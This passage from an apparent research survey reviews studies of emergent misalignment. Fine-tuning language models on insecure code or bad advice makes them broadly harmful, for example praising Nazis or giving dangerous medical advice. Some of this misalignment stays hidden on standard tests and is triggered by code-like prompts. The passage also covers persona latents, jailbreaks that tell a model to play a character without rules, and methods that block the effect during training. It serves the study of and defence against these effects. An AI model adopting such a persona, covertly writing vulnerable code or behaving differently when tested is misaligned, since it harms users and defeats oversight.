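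Cryptographic code would be a practical place to start. *Many Repairs, One Direction* provides 48,000 matched pairs of secure and insecure code, covering ten kinds of misuse in four languages, and 200 separate prompts for generation. Its best method combines the differences within these pairs into one direction. For Llama, this raised the share of secure and structurally valid outputs from 47.5% to 57.2%. The gain was almost as large when the direction was built without the language and kind of misuse being tested, so an SAE would have to beat a baseline that already transfers well within cryptography. Structurally valid code may still not work, so the prompts would first need functional tests.

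## Features that change when a model is trained on insecure code

In steering experiments, researchers pick a latent and change it directly. They can also fine-tune a model, training it further on a small dataset of insecure code, and see which latents change. Such training has affected far more than the code that models write.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with vulnerable Python code. The users don't ask for vulnerabilities, and the assistant doesn't mention them. The fine-tuned model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

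To measure misalignment, the researchers had another model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes nonsense from a damaged model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

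As a control, Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same vulnerable code, but changed the prompts so that users requested the code for a security class. The broad misalignment was largely absent from this copy. Both copies had practiced writing the same vulnerable code, so that practice alone cannot explain the misalignment.

### One dictionary for two models

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* looked for the cause by applying the GPT-4o sparse autoencoder described earlier to the model before and after fine-tuning. Using the same autoencoder on both versions keeps each latent's directions fixed, so its activations can be compared. This assumes that fine-tuning mostly preserves the meaning of those directions, which is plausible for short training but less so for long training.

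The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and also on wrong advice in eight fields, such as health and personal finance. They then worked in four steps:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that tend to elicit misaligned answers, and computed Δᵢ = mean of fᵢ after fine-tuning − mean of fᵢ before.
2. They ranked the latents by this change, averaged over nine misaligned models (one for insecure code and eight for obviously wrong advice), and kept the top 1,000.
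3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of these, they then looked for the strongest steering that left at most 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They kept the ten latents with the strongest effect, checked that subtracting their directions made the misaligned models behave better, and read the texts that activate them.

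Step 3 is necessary because a latent can rise as a side effect of training without influencing the answers.

### The toxic persona latent

The most effective latent ranked tenth by change, and the researchers named it "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules. It separates these jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 0.93.

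When the researchers added this latent's direction to the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character, for instance by wishing for control over everyone's life. Subtracting the direction from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. In the main experiment, the increase in this latent also separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error across all subjects.

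Adding the latent's direction to the original model, without any training, made the model better at predicting the wrong advice and worse at predicting nearly all the correct advice. Fine-tuning on the wrong advice can therefore lower the prediction error just by strengthening the latent, which makes the model sound more like a character who also has opinions about many other subjects.

Six of the other nine latents concern sarcasm or something close to it, such as satirical bad advice and scathing reviews. The remaining three concern fiction and first-person narrative. All ten are about who is speaking and in what tone, and none is about code or vulnerabilities.

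### What happened to the security latents?

Latents for insecure code may have changed without appearing in the final set of ten. Nine latents outside that set rose more than the toxic persona latent, and the set's other nine members ranked between 31st and 573rd by size of increase. The researchers selected the ten for their power to produce misaligned answers, which a latent for buffer overflows would probably lack. The 44 questions are also not about code, so a latent for unsafe database queries would probably be inactive on them both before and after training.

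The researchers repeated the ranking on examples from the training data, where the toxic persona latent came 58th and the three main sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd. This ranking also averages insecure code with eight kinds of advice, so a latent that rose by 4.5 on insecure code alone would average 0.5, the same as one that rose by 0.5 on all nine. Ranking latents for the insecure-code model alone, on coding prompts, would be a better way to find security latents.

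Training on vulnerable code is not enough to activate the toxic persona latent. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul, which human programmers had written, the latent barely responded, and misalignment stayed below 1% as long as the model remained coherent. Perhaps an assistant that keeps handing over vulnerable code suggests a malicious author in a way that ordinary mistakes do not. But the PrimeVul data also differ in style from what GPT-4o would write, so intent may not be the reason.

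### Further training can reverse the behaviour or hide it

The OpenAI researchers took the model they had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, with a score of 0.5% after the same number of steps.

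However, of the two repaired models, the one trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often, and its toxic persona latent did not return to its original level. A model can therefore lose most of its broad misbehaviour while keeping more of its tendency to write insecure code, which suggests that the two are at least partly separate.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then tried to repair them by fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The models could seem aligned on the standard questions but still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the insecure-code training, for example by asking for the answer as a Python string.

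Mixing insecure code and chat data from the start had the same result. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 25.0% of the time with the Python format. When only 20% of the data was insecure code, the rate with the Python format was still 22.3%. Training on secure code might remove the problem more thoroughly than training on chat, since it changes the model's behaviour in the context that triggers the misalignment.

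A latent might detect misalignment that the standard questions miss. In OpenAI's experiments, the toxic persona latent's activation rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were malicious, although the misalignment score was still zero. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on data containing 5% insecure code were misaligned when they had to answer in the Python format. The rise in the latent's activation may therefore have reflected a real problem. The two studies diluted the insecure code with different data, so this evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

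### Most latents that change are unrelated to alignment

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on four open models with public SAEs, using subtly harmful answers about medicine, law and security. The security data consist of advice, so the study tests persona latents but not the effect of training on vulnerable code.

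Their comparison is cleaner than OpenAI's in one respect, because they subtracted the activations of a model fine-tuned on good answers about the same subject, which cancels out changes that come from the subject itself. Even so, most of the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most were unrelated to alignment and responded to particular tokens, the layout of the prompt or the structure of a conversation.

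The researchers read the descriptions and chose 126 latents that sounded relevant, such as those for jailbreaks, manipulation and mockery. Of these, 25 caused misalignment when used for steering, with at most 10% of answers incoherent:

| Model | Latents tried | Latents that caused misalignment | Highest rate with steering | Highest rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
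| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The steering figures are somewhat inflated because they are the best results over many latents and strengths on the same eight questions. The size of a latent's change did not predict its steering effect, so the latents that rise most when a model is fine-tuned on insecure code are not necessarily "security features".

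The researchers chose latents by their descriptions and would not have chosen one for C syntax, so their selection partly assumes the conclusion that personas matter. However, they included a useful check by steering three of the models with 50 random latents from the same list of most-changed latents. The average best misalignment rate was at most 0.2% for the random latents, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones.

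Latents that became less active during fine-tuning also affected misalignment. In Llama, one of them is active when the model describes its role as an assistant. Turning it up in the model trained on harmful medical advice cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. Emergent misalignment may therefore involve losing the assistant persona as well as gaining a worse one.

### Blocking the latents during training

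If a few latents control the broad misbehaviour, holding them back during fine-tuning should prevent it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this with an extra penalty in the training loss:

L = L_task + λ × mean of [Σ ReLU(fᵢ − fᵢ⁰)² + Σ ReLU(fⱼ⁰ − fⱼ)²]

Here f is a latent's activation in the model during training, and f⁰ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. The first sum covers latents that rise with misalignment, and the second covers those that fall. If a latent in the first group rises from 0.2 to 0.7, it adds 0.25 to the penalty. If it falls from 0.2 to 0.1, it adds nothing, so the penalty doesn't discourage changes in harmless directions.

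Researchers chose 20 latents in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by comparing the original model with a version trained on bad financial advice, then steering in both directions as OpenAI had done. With λ = 1,000, misalignment after financial training fell from 40% to 21%. With λ = 100,000, it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent.

An intermediate penalty on the same 20 latents also reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six other training domains, one of which was vulnerable code from PrimeVul. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the trained task fell by about 4%. The other five domains were advice, so the average is weak evidence about code.

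Penalising 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment, and penalising the 20 that changed most reduced it only partly. This agrees with Vetter and colleagues' finding that how much a latent changes is a poor guide to its effect.

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs (passes through the data), misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. Replacing the activations at the penalised layer with those of the original model removed it again, and a new search found other latents at that layer that could control it. The misalignment had apparently returned through directions that the 20 latents did not cover. Blocking a security concept with a fixed list of latents could fail in the same way.

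In BLOCK-EM, "performance on the trained task" means that the model still gives the bad advice or writes the vulnerable code. The method is not meant to make code safer, and it doesn't. The result is interesting for security because it suggests that a model can learn such a task with much less of the broader change in character.

An SAE is not always necessary. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* describes a method by Casademunt and colleagues that removes chosen directions from the activations during fine-tuning. When the directions came from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, the method reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. BLOCK-EM did better than four baselines, including steering and a general penalty for departing from the original model's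 outputs, but this method was not one of them.

Some simple interventions make misalignment worse. Nadaf cites an experiment from the same 2026 paper in which steering away from a persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model and one run per condition.

### Insecure code and teaching code compared

Nadaf examined the original control more closely in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, without an SAE. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf found activation directions for the kind of speaker. The model processed the same answer after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and after one that described the speaker as careful, so the difference in activations reflects the supposed speaker. The sets of directions from four subject areas, including code, had an average overlap of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008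 for random sets.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on insecure code and on the teaching version, and measured the shift towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions as

M = mean log-probability of misaligned answers − mean log-probability of aligned answers

The gradient shows how the first training step would change M. Insecure code pushed M up more than the teaching version did in 69% of 75 question groups. The difference was consistent but small, about 7% of the push that both versions shared. M also rose on average in both runs as training continued.

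The models' actual answers did not follow the expected order. The original model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the teaching version were, if anything, worse, at 4.5% to 8.0%. These rates are low and the ranges overlap, so the results do not show that a teaching purpose causes harm, but the original contrast between the insecure and teaching datasets did not appear in this model.

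Dubiński and colleagues found a different weakness in the control. GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version looked aligned on ordinary questions, as in the original experiment, but became misaligned when told that the task was for educational purposes. Stating a good purpose in the training data may therefore limit when misalignment appears without preventing it.

### Competing explanations

One explanation is that the model infers from its training data what kind of character is writing. An assistant that repeatedly supplies vulnerable code without warning is probably careless or malicious, and the model applies this character everywhere. The persona latents fit this account well, as does the original teaching control. OpenAI also found emergent misalignment in o3-mini after rewarding wrong answers and insecure code. A reward contains far less information than a written example, which suggests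 that the model had already learned such a character.

Nadaf provides further causal evidence from a model trained on bad advice instead of insecure code. Removing the speaker directions throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the intervention may have removed its ability to play any bad character. Adding the directions to the original model better tests whether they can cause the behaviour, and it produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

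A second explanation is that the breadth is a by-product of optimisation, because training strengthens directions that help with the narrow task and some of these also affect unrelated answers. The large push shared by insecure and teaching code supports this explanation, as does Nadaf's finding that the first step of training on ordinary chat was slightly better aligned with the direction that raises M than the first step on insecure code was.

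To test the two explanations, Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects, expecting a stronger effect if the model was inferring a character. The probability of misaligned answers rose more than it did when the adjustments learned from each subject separately were added together. But the result reversed when the measure also included aligned answers, and the judged rate of misaligned answers was not reliably higher than for single subjects. The test therefore favours the first explanation only weakly.

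Other explanations may be compatible with the persona account. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues showing that a broad change of character is an easier solution for the model than a narrow one. Vetter and colleagues cite Minegishi and colleagues' superposition explanation, in which training data are more likely to cause misalignment if their latents lie close to toxic ones. Strengthening a latent for unsafe code would then also strengthen nearby toxic latents through interference. Overlap between code and toxicity cannot be the whole explanation where the teaching control works, because the same code should activate much the same code latents with or without the teaching context.

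The effect may depend heavily on the experimental setup. Nadaf cites Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that it largely fails to reproduce across open models. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* also cites Minder and colleagues, who object that training only on narrow data is unrealistic and recommend mixing in benign examples. The conditional misalignment results partly answer this objection, because models trained on mixed data still behaved harmfully in coding contexts. They also make negative results harder to interpret, since a model that passes the standard questions may still fail when the prompt looks like code.
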